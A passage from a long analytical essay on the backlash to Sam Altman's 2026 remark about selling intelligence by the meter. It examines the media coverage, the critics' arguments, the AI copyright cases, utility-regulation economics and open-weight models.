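On 13 March, the British humor site The Poke published a collection of responses, *Ultra tech bro Sam Altman wants to put all 'intelligence'* (2026). The headline continues "behind a paywall and nobody is buying it", and the article promises "15 brilliant clap backs". The introduction calls Altman "the crown prince of AI" and his plan "aggressively capitalist", but doesn't mention the summit, BlackRock or anything else he said there. The article gives readers Chief Nerd's post, a paraphrase of it ("take all of your stuff away and then sell it back to you") and a list of rude responses.

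The Poke used the word "paywall", which changes the accusation. A paywall keeps out anyone who hasn't paid, while a meter lets people in and charges them for what they use, so a light user might pay very little. Altman did talk about exclusion at the summit, but as a danger to avoid, and The Poke's readers had no way of knowing that. The headline also claimed that "nobody" was buying it, which a list of fifteen responses cannot support.

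### Fuller quotations and milder verdicts

The Blaze, a conservative outlet, quoted much more of the talk. Andrew Chapados's article included the whole meter sentence and then most of the scarcity argument, including the passage on rich people, so anyone who read to the end could see that Altman was describing something he wanted to prevent. The article dated the summit only as "Wednesday", which suggests that it appeared within a week of the event.

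Chapados was still suspicious. He wrote that Altman had likened AI to "lifesaving utilities that are typically viewed as human rights". Altman had named electricity and water, but Chapados added the reference to human rights, which makes the meter sound crueler. Most people who regard water as a human right are also billed for it. Altman also said the best thing was to flood the market, and Chapados wrote that this "seemingly means the flooding should go through OpenAI".

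Stargate was supposed to involve $500 billion of investment by 2029. According to Chapados, only the site in Abilene, Texas, was operating, and another in Port Washington, Wisconsin, was due to open in 2028. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had just backed out of a planned expansion of Stargate in Texas because of trouble with the financing. Altman's answer to the fear of expensive intelligence was to build enough capacity. These details bear on his remark more directly than most of the mockery did, because they mean that people would have to wait for that capacity.

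Kevin Okemwa was more favorable. Windows Central's *Sam Altman wants to turn AI into a utility* begins with OpenAI's finances, citing a report that the company could lose $14 billion in 2026, and presents metered pricing as a possible way out. Okemwa argued that paying for AI like a utility could be better for users, because each would be billed for what they used, though he was less sure this was true for heavy users. He pointed out that people already pay for AI, and that OpenAI had started to make money from the free tier through advertisements. The article also asked readers whether they would prefer utility pricing to a monthly subscription, a question that most people who responded angrily on X treated as settled.

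On 16 March, Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* (2026) reported the remark as ordinary business news. It quoted the full sentence and explained that customers would pay for the tokens they used.

Business Insider, indy100, The Cool Down and UNILAD Tech also covered the remark, but fewer journalists had listened to the talk than the number of outlets suggests. Okemwa credited Business Insider for the remark, and his account of scarcity ends almost word for word like Dellinger's. Gizmodo describes companies that must "charge more per unit or just not meet demand", and Windows Central describes firms forced to "charge more per unit for model tokens or just not meet demand". One writer may have drawn on the other, or both on a third article.

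Altman's warning about scarcity was conditional. Okemwa, who was not hostile to him, turned it into a forecast that computing power would become scarcer and that higher prices or unmet demand would follow. Dellinger at least went on to say that a rapid expansion of processing power could avoid that outcome.

### What people objected to

The responses on X were short, and many were only insults. Bryce Greene, for example, wrote that "a proper society" would have thrown Altman into a pit full of spikes three years ago. People who gave a reason usually gave one of the same few.

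The most quotable complaint was that OpenAI had taken people's work and now wanted to charge them for it. Truthstream Media, an account in The Poke's collection, imagined Altman admitting that he had stolen everyone's knowledge and art, then adding, "we're gonna put a meter on it and sell it back to you". This complaint is about training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and images that other people made. The people making it would presumably also object to a flat subscription, but Altman's mention of a meter prompted them to raise it, and his phrase "from us" gave them something specific to attack.

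Others disliked the idea of paying to think. The Poke's "paywall" expressed this fear, and a user called Ayub, whose entire response was "Very Orwellian words", probably shared it. The fear depends on taking "intelligence" to mean human thinking, when Altman meant the output of a model. But he chose the word where an engineer might have said "computing" or "AI services". Tom's Guide's *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'*, which covered the remark when it resurfaced in May, explained the unease by saying that "electricity powers machines, but intelligence powers human decision-making". The worry is that if people come to depend on a model for part of their thinking, the company that sets its price will have more power over them than a seller of ordinary software has.

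A more practical complaint was that households were already paying for AI through their electricity bills and would now have to pay OpenAI as well. Gizmodo called AI's expansion "a major pain point for residents" who live near the data centers. Altman himself raised the problem of electricity costs later in the talk, but the clip ended long before that point.

Critics also cited OpenAI's history. An account called Bark wrote, "OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit. Open source. For everyone," then listed what Altman had done since, including raising billions, closing the source code and converting the company to for-profit. According to RoboRhythms' *Sam Altman Compared AI to Electricity. He Made the Case Against Himself* (2026), a Reddit comment with 2,600 upvotes simply quoted OpenAI's 2015 aim to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The comment was effective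 without any argument because readers could compare that aim with Altman's remark themselves. The blog credits the quoted words to Altman personally, but they come from OpenAI's launch announcement.

RoboRhythms also describes Reddit users who "want local models to win". They mean open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. People who do this pay for the computer and electricity but not for tokens. Unlike the other critics, these users see the meter as something a person with a good enough computer can avoid, without OpenAI behaving better or the government stepping in.

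A few Reddit users criticized the comparison itself. One pointed out that no single company owns electricity and that governments regulate the companies selling it, often including their prices, so OpenAI would earn "thin margins" if it became a utility. Another thought that Altman "wants to be the oil company, not the electric company" and knew that this would sound worse. These commenters had noticed that Altman wanted to bill like a utility without taking on a utility's obligations, an ambiguity his interviewer had not questioned.

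Several of these complaints conflict. People who think OpenAI stole the world's knowledge may want it to stop selling the product, while people who fear being priced out want more access to it. If OpenAI expanded access by building more data centers, people who mainly want lower power bills could be worse off. All three groups could object to Altman's remark without agreeing on what OpenAI should do instead.

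### Objections from left and right

The objectors came from different political camps. Greene is a left-wing writer who has contributed to the media watchdog FAIR. The Poke's collection also includes a post by Alexander Dugin, the Russian ultranationalist philosopher, who called the remark "absolutely disgusting words" from a "totally disgusting guy". The Blaze's article shows that some of the hostility came from the American conservative press.

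The Blaze's response is more surprising because Altman had used arguments that American conservatives usually like, speaking against central planning and appealing to "all the history of capitalism". Chapados quoted both passages but was not persuaded. His comment about where the flooding would come from suggests why. A conservative can support a free market with many sellers and still distrust a market that one company floods. The left had a related worry. An account called arvo färt, whose politics are unclear, complained of executives who go on stage to say they are "making the world worse because it will make them money".

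These reactions make it harder to dismiss the backlash as one party's reflex or as coming only from people who object to business in general, though they don't establish how common the objection was on either side.

### Which earlier disputes came up

By March, OpenAI was already in arguments over energy, public money and the Pentagon. Gizmodo twice connected the meter remark to these arguments.

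The first objection was to power costs. Dellinger blamed Altman's industry for "skyrocketing energy costs across the country" and called it "a bold choice" for Altman to bring up energy. That accusation is too sweeping, because the effect on bills varies from place to place. Dellinger added that OpenAI and other firms had agreed to pay the energy costs of their projects. If they keep that agreement, they will go further than OpenAI did in its October letter to the White House.

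Dellinger also connected the remark to the federal backstop that Friar had brought up in November. He found it "hard not to recall" her comments, and wrote that Altman had then "echoed" them by calling the government the insurer of last resort. In fact, Altman had spoken first. Dellinger did note that both executives later walked the suggestion back.

Dellinger went on to argue that calling intelligence a utility is "a tacit acknowledgement" that it will need government subsidy, as other utilities do. This is the weakest step in the article, because American power companies recover most of their costs from customers' bills, and Altman had mentioned utilities to explain how customers would pay. If anything, a business that charges its users by the meter has less need of a subsidy. The tax credit that OpenAI had requested in October was better evidence for Dellinger's suspicion, since it is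 public money whether or not anybody calls the product a utility.

Dellinger's article on the meter remark does not mention Altman's earlier remark in India that it also takes a lot of energy to train a human, and neither do the articles in Fortune, The Blaze and Windows Central. The comparison would have been easy to make. Gizmodo had covered the India remark in a separate article and reported that people on social media called it "dystopian" and "deeply antisocial and antihuman", much the same reaction as the meter clip drew. In both remarks Altman described minds in industrial terms, first as something that takes energy to produce and then as something to sell by the unit.

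The Pentagon contract came up in Chapados's Blaze article only through a "related" link, placed between two paragraphs, to a story about Altman telling staff that they have no say in military actions. Readers would notice the link, and it might well affect what they thought of Altman, but Chapados himself makes no argument about the military. News sites often choose such links by topic or by a person's name, sometimes automatically, and can change them after publication. So although the link shows that The Blaze had another unflattering story about Altman, it doesn't establish that anyone there thought the contract and the meter remark were connected.

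Readers may have connected the remark to the Pentagon contract themselves. The campaign to get people to leave ChatGPT over that contract was less than two weeks old when Chief Nerd posted the clip, and people who had just deleted the app were unlikely to give Altman the benefit of the doubt. Nobody can tell from the responses how many of their writers were already angry.

### How large the reaction was

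RoboRhythms, a marketing blog that recommends AI tools, reported that a Reddit thread about the remark drew 1,700 comments in 48 hours. It placed the thread in r/singularity, a forum for people interested in rapid AI progress. The figure is plausible for a forum of that size but unconfirmed, and the blog is not a careful source. It misattributes OpenAI's launch announcement to Altman and states that "the crowd nodded" at the summit, without saying who saw this.

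Even if the count of 1,700 comments is accurate, it doesn't show how many people objected to Altman's remark, because two users arguing can post dozens of comments and some commenters presumably defended him. Gizmodo's article had 36 comments. The Poke reproduced Chief Nerd's post without a view count, so its article doesn't show how many people watched the clip.

The Poke's collection is even less useful as a measure of opinion, because its responses were selected in several stages. People who followed Chief Nerd, or someone who shared the post, were more likely to see the clip. Viewers with strong feelings were more likely to respond, and anyone who thought metered pricing sounded reasonable but wrote nothing was left out. The Poke then picked the responses that would make its readers laugh at Altman.

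The Poke's collection of fifteen insults doesn't show how many people disliked the remark. Suppose a million people watched the clip and only one in a thousand disliked it enough to post an insult. The Poke would still have had 1,000 insults to choose from, and it could have published the same article if half of the million had been furious.

The way the clip spread also skewed the responses. Most of the posts that The Poke collected appear to be quote posts, in which a user shares someone else's post with their own comment above it. Truthstream Media's followers would then have read the line about stolen knowledge before they heard Altman speak, and Bark's followers would have read the history of OpenAI's broken promises first. Some of the people who objected later in the day were therefore responding to a critic's portrayal of Altman as well as to Altman himself, so adding up their posts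 would count the early critics' influence more than once.

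## The critics' arguments and the replies to them

Several of the people who posted angrily about Altman's remark had a point. One of their complaints, that OpenAI had stolen what it was selling, was already in court when he spoke.

### Taken and sold back

The Poke accused Altman of wanting to sell people their own stuff "at a premium". A more careful version of this complaint is that OpenAI copied text that writers and journalists had spent years producing, without asking or paying, and used it to build a product that would be much worse without it. OpenAI now charges people, including writers, for that product, which competes with writers for readers. This argument does not depend on the model containing anyone's book.

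In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal judge to rule against a group of book authors without a trial, and explained how it uses other people's text. According to its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), training a useful model takes hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words. OpenAI removes duplicates, converts the text into numbers and cuts it into excerpts. The model then predicts the next word of an excerpt. After "drink red wine with", for example, it might give "chicken" a 35% chance and "beef" 20%. The training software compares this prediction with the word that came next and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (up to trillions of them) that produce its predictions. It repeats this millions of times. OpenAI also tests the model on text held back from training, because a model that had only memorized its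 excerpts would do badly there.

Someone who buys tokens is therefore paying for new predictions. The price covers chips and electricity, plus whatever the seller adds to recover the cost of training. Buyers seldom receive a copy of anyone's article. In a parallel case that news publishers brought, OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 word-for-word reproductions, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates.

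So "sells it back" is a poor description of what ChatGPT produces, but the complaint about what OpenAI took is much stronger. *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion* (2026), the plaintiff authors' filing, covers 194 books and alleges that OpenAI employees downloaded books from Library Genesis, a well-known pirate site, in the autumn of 2018 and downloaded more later. In its GPT-3 paper, OpenAI allegedly replaced labels containing the site's name with "Books1" and "Books2".

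OpenAI answers that only two of the models in the case, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, were trained on Library Genesis, and that this happened "long before" the release of ChatGPT. This defense is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT on GPT-3.5. The news publishers cite a collection of more than 1.8 million New York Times articles, which PPC Land reports OpenAI obtained under a license that allowed only noncommercial education, research and technology development in linguistics.

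It is harder to say what the writers should have received. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI set aside $10 billion a year and divided it among writers by word count. A 100,000-word book in a ten-trillion-word dataset would earn its author $100 a year. Authors would object that a good book teaches a model more than the same number of words from a web forum, and they may well be right. But even $1,000 a year would not make up for losing a large part of their readership, which many of them fear.

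### Where the courts stand

American law allows copying without permission if the use is fair. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. A purpose counts in the copier's favor if it is "transformative", meaning the copy does something new instead of replacing the original.

As of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled whether AI training is fair use, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). Two federal judges in California had ruled on the question in June 2025. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. Meta won the other case, but Judge Vince Chhabria considered the record thin and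 warned that companies training on copyrighted works will often "dramatically undermine the market for those works". EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that each judge addressed only the uses in front of him, so neither gave the industry general permission.

The first appeals court ruling in this group of cases went against Ross Intelligence, an AI company. Ross had trained a legal search engine using thousands of headnotes, the short statements of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for the Westlaw database. On 29 September 2026 Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held for the Third Circuit that this was not fair use, because Ross hoped to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. The judge called it "no more than an ordinary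 copyright case" and noted that Ross's system only returned passages from court opinions and wrote nothing new. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers nevertheless expected the reasoning to come up in other AI cases almost immediately. The authors suing OpenAI can use the reasoning about competition.

The authors' case and the publishers' case are both before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. He accepted 56 briefs from outside parties on 6 November, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026), and had yet to rule. The authors' case covers models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, so his decision will not directly cover newer ones such as GPT-5.4.

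The Trump administration has sided with OpenAI in its copyright litigation, in a statement that doesn't bind the court. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* explains that the government wants judges to treat training and the model's output as separate uses, and to deal with any copied passages when they appear in the output. The Copyright Office had been more cautious in May 2025. It thought copying expressive works from pirate sites to generate competing material was unlikely to be fair use, especially where the copier could reasonably have bought a license.

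The two sides disagree about what counts as harm. If a model trained on thousands of romance novels writes a new one that copies no passage from any of them, a reader might buy it instead of a human author's book. The authors say this damages the market for their work, while OpenAI and the government say copyright doesn't protect anybody from competition by new, non-infringing books. Scale favors the authors' side. The news publishers calculate that a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's prices, or two-thirds of a cent each, a rate at which no human rival has ever worked. But human novelists also learn from the novels they read and then compete with them. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) quotes the Authors Alliance, a writers' group that supports OpenAI here, warning that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the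 technology that prompted it".

The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI could have paid for its training data. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which speaks for rights holders, argues that "robust" markets for training licenses already exist. Sag (2026), a law professor, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. Both could be true, because a company can negotiate with a few hundred publishers but can't find and pay the writer of every forum post.

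If Stein rules for OpenAI, the copying will be lawful, but that won't settle whether the writers got a fair deal. If he rules for the writers, OpenAI could still charge by the token, and would probably charge more to cover the licenses. The government warns that compulsory licensing would favor the companies best able to afford it, so a victory for writers could make the next complaint, about access, harder to answer.

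### People who cannot pay

Metered pricing cuts off people who run out of money. Losing access hurts them more as AI becomes part of schoolwork, job applications and dealings with officials, and the unpaid "intelligence bill" that Gizmodo imagined becomes a practical problem. Tom's Guide adds that some people may afford only weaker models, which would widen the gap between them and those who can buy the best.

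Altman's answer was to flood the market, which has some merit because extra capacity pushes the price down towards the cost if suppliers compete. At March 2026 prices, ten 750-word exchanges a day with GPT-5.4 cost about $5 a month without hidden reasoning, and the same use of the smallest model in the family cost a little over 40 cents. A company can recover that from advertising, and a school or library could pay it for its students or visitors.

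But somebody still has to decide to do that. A price cut from $5 to 50 cents doesn't help a person who has no money or no way to pay online. Extra capacity may also go to other customers first. In Rev's transcript, Altman describes large Indian companies asking how much capacity they could buy and "How long can we reserve it for?" In a shortage, customers with reservations get served, and people who pay nothing are the easiest to keep waiting.

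Altman's own remarks raise doubts about how soon a flood would arrive. He claimed at the summit that costs had fallen a thousandfold, but he also described OpenAI as "always being capacity constrained" and said he was "hoping for a miracle" in efficiency to give the company time to build. Cheaper answers had evidently led people to ask for more of them, and for harder ones. That is good for the people who get the answers, but capacity was still scarce.

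Lower prices also do less for people who are competing with someone richer. If a tenant spends $1 on AI help to fight an eviction and the landlord's lawyers spend $1,000, a tenfold price cut gives both sides ten times as much help, and the landlord still has 1,000 times as much as the tenant. The tenant may still be better off, since going from no legal help to decent help probably matters more than whatever the landlord's last $900 buys. So abundance could help poor people a great deal and still leave them at a disadvantage against richer opponents.

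More supply also doesn't necessarily mean more suppliers. Altman predicted that the science behind AI would become common knowledge and "fit on a T-shirt", and that companies would differ perhaps most of all in "who has the infrastructure and how much of it". If he is right, a building boom strengthens whoever can afford to build. Three big sellers could double the market's capacity and still keep prices well above cost, provided none of them started a price war. Altman has written that he doesn't want power over AI to become too concentrated, and that the democratic process should remain "more powerful than companies", as Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports. The expansion of supply he argues for would do nothing to achieve either goal.

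### What a regulated utility has to do

Some critics said that if intelligence is going to be a utility, as Altman described it, the government should regulate it like one.

In the United States, a state commission usually oversees investor-owned power companies. These companies have a duty to serve, meaning they must supply anyone in their area who pays the approved rate and follows the rules. They can disconnect people who don't pay, though usually only after giving notice, and many states forbid it in dangerous weather. RoboRhythms writes that a regulated OpenAI would have to serve low-income customers "often below cost", but such discounts come from programs separate from the duty to serve, funded by other customers or taxpayers.

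The company also needs approval for its rates. The commission first works out how much revenue it may collect in a year:

Allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)

Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years it lasts. The last item pays lenders and shareholders for the use of their money, which is why economists call the method rate-of-return regulation.

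An imaginary AI utility has $10 billion invested in chips and buildings (all numbers are illustrative). It spends $2 billion a year on electricity, staff and other running costs. Its equipment lasts five years, so annual depreciation is $2 billion, and taxes are $200 million a year. The commission allows an annual return of 8%, or $800 million. The company may therefore collect $5 billion a year. If it expects to sell 1,000 trillion tokens in that time, the rate is $5 per million.

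RoboRhythms says regulators cap a utility's profit margin at 8 to 12 percent, but this claim confuses profit margin with return on capital. If a utility's annual revenue is half its capital, an 8 percent return on capital is a 16 percent profit margin.

The formula also rewards building. If the imaginary company invests another $10 billion, its allowed return goes up by $800 million a year, even if the old equipment could have met demand. Economists call this the Averch–Johnson effect, and commissions try to contain it by refusing to count wasteful spending. An AI company might like parts of this arrangement. Altman complained at the summit about having to commit to infrastructure so far in advance, and a regulated utility can recover such spending from customers who can't switch to another supplier. RoboRhythms is probably right that shareholders expecting OpenAI's growth would hate an 8%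 return, though OpenAI's lenders might be very happy with the arrangement.

AI would be awkward to regulate this way. Power lines last for decades, while AI chips can become outdated in a few years. Costs also change faster than commissions act. If the cost of an answer falls tenfold in a year, a rate based on last year's costs would protect the company from having to cut its prices.

The usual reason for regulating a utility is that it is a natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Local power lines are the standard example, since a second set of poles down the same street would be a waste. Training a model is a little like this, because several companies each spend large sums to produce similar models when in principle one model could serve everybody. But inference needs more chips for more customers, so a supplier's costs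 keep growing with its sales. A developer can also switch suppliers far more easily than a household can change its power lines.

In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were selling models of roughly comparable strength, with Chinese companies some months behind. That looks like an expensive industry with a few large sellers, not a natural monopoly. If those sellers stop competing, competition policy can deal with it, whereas price regulation makes most sense where competition can't work. Regulators may have a better case in chips or data centers, if one company comes to control something that all its rivals need.

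Some proposals borrow from utility law without setting prices. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman suggested rules requiring dominant suppliers to treat customers equally, and limits on owning businesses at several levels of the industry. They also proposed a public option, a government-run alternative to the private suppliers.

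Public provision has already begun on a small scale. In 2025, California passed a law that set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The same year, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, an open model trained while respecting website owners' requests to be left out. A public model like this answers two complaints, since people can use it without buying metered access from a company and it takes less from those who object. Altman himself had suggested in November 2025 that governments might own computing capacity, but a public body would have to spend on the scale of the largest companies to match them.

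OpenAI published a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, on 6 April 2026. It proposed rethinking everything from the tax system to the length of the workday, according to Goldman (2026) in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. Critics called the proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Whatever the merits of the proposals, OpenAI has an obvious interest in a debate about the whole economy rather than its own rates.

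The formula gives little support to Gizmodo's claim that calling AI a utility concedes a need for subsidy, since customers cover all the costs and the investors' return. Governments do sometimes subsidize utilities to reach people who wouldn't otherwise get service, for instance by lending cheaply to extend power lines to remote farms or by helping poor households with their bills. If the public decided that everyone should have good AI, somebody would have to pay for those who couldn't, but that subsidy would follow from a promise of universal access, which Altman did not make.

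### Running the model yourself

The Reddit users who hoped "local models" would win instead favored no longer buying from OpenAI and running an open-weight model, which RoboRhythms says has "zero per-query cost".

That leaves out the electricity and, more importantly, the computer. A $2,400 machine that lasts four years costs $50 a month. At March's prices, its owner would need to have almost a hundred of those 750-word exchanges a day before buying the machine became cheaper than paying OpenAI for GPT-5.4. For the smallest model in the family, it would take more than a thousand a day. A data center keeps its chips busy by sharing them among many customers, while a home computer is idle most of the time. Running a model at home makes more financial sense for people who already own a powerful machine, and some people have other reasons to do it, such as keeping their documents private or knowing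 that no company can cut them off.

The best open models also need more memory than most people's computers have. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes, so the model would need sixteen of them. Smaller models run on home computers and are good enough for many everyday tasks, but somebody who relies on one has a weaker assistant than somebody who pays for the strongest.

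Businesses have less trouble with hardware, and some American ones have chosen Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, many of them open-weight. He called Qwen very good, fast and cheap. A company with plenty of money and engineers would be unlikely to choose a model that was much worse at the job, though one example doesn't show how common such choices are.

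Open models probably benefit ordinary people mostly indirectly. Any hosting company can run an open model and sell access to it, so a customer who dislikes one host's price can get the same model from another. These customers still pay by the token, but they don't have to buy it "from us," as Altman put it. The competition also limits what OpenAI can charge for anything an open model does equally well. Altman acknowledged part of this at the summit, where he said China was leading in open source and in the cheapest inference for models two generations old.

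He kept the frontier for the United States, and OpenAI can still charge more there. The limit on its prices also depends on other companies continuing to give their models away. A developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, but it can charge for the next one.

### Dull users and smart machines

The technology critic Paris Marx made the most hostile of these arguments in an essay for Disconnect. Marx accuses the industry of "enclosing" intelligence, as landlords once fenced off common land. Marx argues that chatbots are not intelligent, that they make their users duller, and that the companies will then "try to sell smarts back to us". Like Gizmodo, Marx quotes the meter remark before the line about "too cheap to meter", though Altman said them in the opposite order.

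The first claim rests on how chatbots work. Marx writes that they depend on pattern recognition, don't understand their responses and have "no ability to determine the accuracy" of them. The last part was out of date before Altman spoke. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students, enough for a gold medal. The solutions were full written proofs, and the problems were new, so the models could not have copied the answers from their training data. By 2026 coding tools also routinely had a model run the program it had written, read the error messages and fix what had failed, which is one way to check an answer's accuracy.

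Models still make mistakes that a competent person wouldn't, and their wrong answers can be worded as confidently as their right ones. Marx could also say that a proof doesn't show understanding, if understanding requires something like consciousness. That would be reasonable, but it wouldn't affect the argument about selling intelligence, because customers pay for the proof or the finished report, whatever we call the process that produced it. The essay's warning that people will come to depend on chatbots is also stronger if chatbots are capable.

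For the second claim, that chatbots dull their users, Marx quotes two studies without naming them. The statement that chatbot users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels" comes from *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT. They asked 54 people to write short essays while wearing sensors that measured electrical activity in the brain. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third had no help. The ChatGPT group showed weaker connections between brain regions, and most of its members could not accurately quote from an essay they had just written.

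It makes sense that people remember less of an essay if a machine wrote much of it. But the study had only about 18 people in each group, and only 18 of the 54 came back for a fourth session, in which they switched methods. Less brain activity is also to be expected when a tool does part of a task, as when people do arithmetic with a calculator, so it doesn't establish that they had become less able to think.

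Marx's other quotation, about "the deterioration of cognitive faculties", comes from *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft. They surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and collected 936 examples of that use. People who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically about its answers. The survey relied on self-reports from a single point in time, so it couldn't measure deterioration. The words Marx quotes are a general point in the introduction about technologies that people use "improperly", not a finding about generative AI.

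There is better evidence for what Marx says about students and tests, although the essay cites no study. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems, but on a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without a chatbot. A second version of the chatbot, which gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers, largely removed the harm. So the harm came from students letting the chatbot solve the problems for them, which a different design could discourage.

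The experiment supports a warning about using chatbots for homework, but it is far from showing that chatbots are making the public less intelligent. None of these studies examined whether people who had lost a skill then paid for AI to replace it.

Marx also mentions people who had mental breakdowns after becoming dependent on chatbots. Those cases are much more serious than a poor exam result, but individual stories can't show how common such breakdowns are, and they have little to do with how OpenAI charges.

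Metered pricing could either increase or reduce how much of their thinking people hand over to AI. A company that sells tokens earns more when people hand over more, so it has a reason to encourage the habit, whereas heavy use under a flat subscription costs the company money. But a meter also gives users a reason to use AI less. A student with a subscription or a free account pays nothing extra to have the chatbot write one more essay, while a student on a meter would at least have to decide whether the essay was worth the money.

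## The clip's return in May, and what polls and votes show

An account on X posted the meter remark again, in capital letters, on 25 May 2026, more than ten weeks after the BlackRock summit. Tom's Guide reported the next day that Altman had made it during "a recent appearance", so readers who had missed the row in March had no reason to think it was old. The article soon had long comment threads on Lemmy, a network of discussion forums on separate servers.

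### The complaints the second time round

Tom's Guide was fairer to Altman than most of the March coverage. It called his analogy "surprisingly logical", because most people connect to a grid and pay for the electricity they use, and software companies already rent AI models in much the same way. It also took the phrase "too cheap to meter" as a sign that OpenAI wants intelligence to be abundant.

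The article mostly repeated arguments made against the comparison in March: a few companies would control access to advanced reasoning, richer people would get the better models, and OpenAI had trained its models on the work of people it never paid. It also raised the question of what happens when "schools, workplaces and governments" depend on privately owned systems. A school district that has rebuilt its lessons around one company's model would find it much harder to cancel over price than an individual would, even if the price had been low when the district signed up.

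The article also gave more space to data centers. It pointed out that AI already resembles a utility in how much electricity, water and land it uses, and that communities across the country were fighting new sites. The environmental activist Erin Brockovich had recently launched a public map of data centers. Gizmodo had mentioned residents' complaints in March, but had focused mostly on power bills.

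One Lemmy post linking to Tom's Guide received 347 points and 112 comments. In one copy of the discussion, *Sam Altman says OpenAI wants to sell intelligence like a utility*, the most popular comment mocked the journalist's biography. In the next, a user asked why anyone with "a pretty decent source of intelligence right there inside my head" should pay for it on a meter. Another user said friends who teach had warned about pupils who can't read or concentrate and who ask why they should learn something AI can do for them. None of the four most popular comments was about data centers.

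A software developer in the thread defended AI, writing that he was building startups with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and getting more done than ever. Ten people voted his comment down and five voted it up. Someone asked what he would do once Anthropic charged by the token "at a rate that actually reflects their costs". He replied that if the $200-a-month subscription disappeared, he would probably move to another company that was still selling below cost, and run more models on his own computer even if they slowed him down.

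That exchange raised a worry about metering that had been less prominent in March, when critics mostly pictured a poor person who couldn't pay at all. Heavy users on flat subscriptions have the most to lose from a switch to metered pricing, because lighter users or investors currently cover part of the cost of serving them. Some of these heavy users are not AI enthusiasts. An academic in the thread who hated AI described colleagues who found it too useful to give up and whose employers reimbursed their $100 and $200 plans.

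In a second thread with the same title, the top comment (75 upvotes) was about jobs. It said the fear of large layoffs was justified even if replacing people with AI ended in disaster. Lichtenberg's Fortune article had also opened with jobs in March, but the meter remark drew much more of the anger then.

### How the remark acquired a new date

Noqta's *Altman Pitches AI as a Metered Utility Like Electricity at BlackRock Summit* (2026), published on a Tunisian site on 28 May, dated the speech to 25 May, "this week", although Altman had made the remark on 11 March. The article said he spoke on the same day that Pope Leo issued an encyclical (a formal papal letter) about AI and human dignity, which it called "The Vatican Counterpunch". It also offered an explanation for the remark's supposed timing.

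Noqta's error probably came from taking the date of a post on X for the date of the speech. Noqta lists Tom's Guide as its source, and the Tom's Guide article called the appearance recent without saying when it took place. The article embedded the post, which was dated May 25, 2026 and gave no date for the speech. Noqta also names the summit and gives figures for OpenAI's revenue and losses, none of which are in Tom's Guide, so the writer had evidently looked at another source and still missed the error.

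Comparing Altman's view of intelligence with the Pope's is reasonable regardless of when each expressed it, but Noqta's wrong date makes two unrelated events look like an exchange. It is also unfair to Altman, because someone who remembered the anger in March and then read that he made the remark in late May would conclude that he had heard the objections and repeated himself.

Noqta added a concern that American coverage had missed. If the best models are sold by the token in US dollars, companies and public bodies in Tunisia will be paying a foreign supplier for something they increasingly need. A fall in the local currency would raise the price they pay even if OpenAI's rates stayed the same. Noqta proposed combining open-weight models with computing capacity within the region.

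IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell*, from June, correctly dated the speech to March and quoted the whole sentence from Rev's transcript. But it also reported that users would buy intelligence "by the unit rather than through subscriptions". Altman said nothing about ending subscriptions, and his comparison to electricity doesn't imply it, since many electricity customers pay a fixed monthly charge as well as a rate for each kilowatt-hour.

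So a fuller quotation didn't prevent misreading, any more than it had in March. But the short version makes errors much easier, because it leaves out the date, the question Altman was answering and what he said next. A writer on a deadline fills those gaps with current news, which in late May included an encyclical. Someone who suspects a problem can check in a few minutes, and Marx's essay for Disconnect, though hostile to Altman throughout, puts the speech in March. But nothing in the post would make a reader suspect that it was old.

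### What Americans thought of AI

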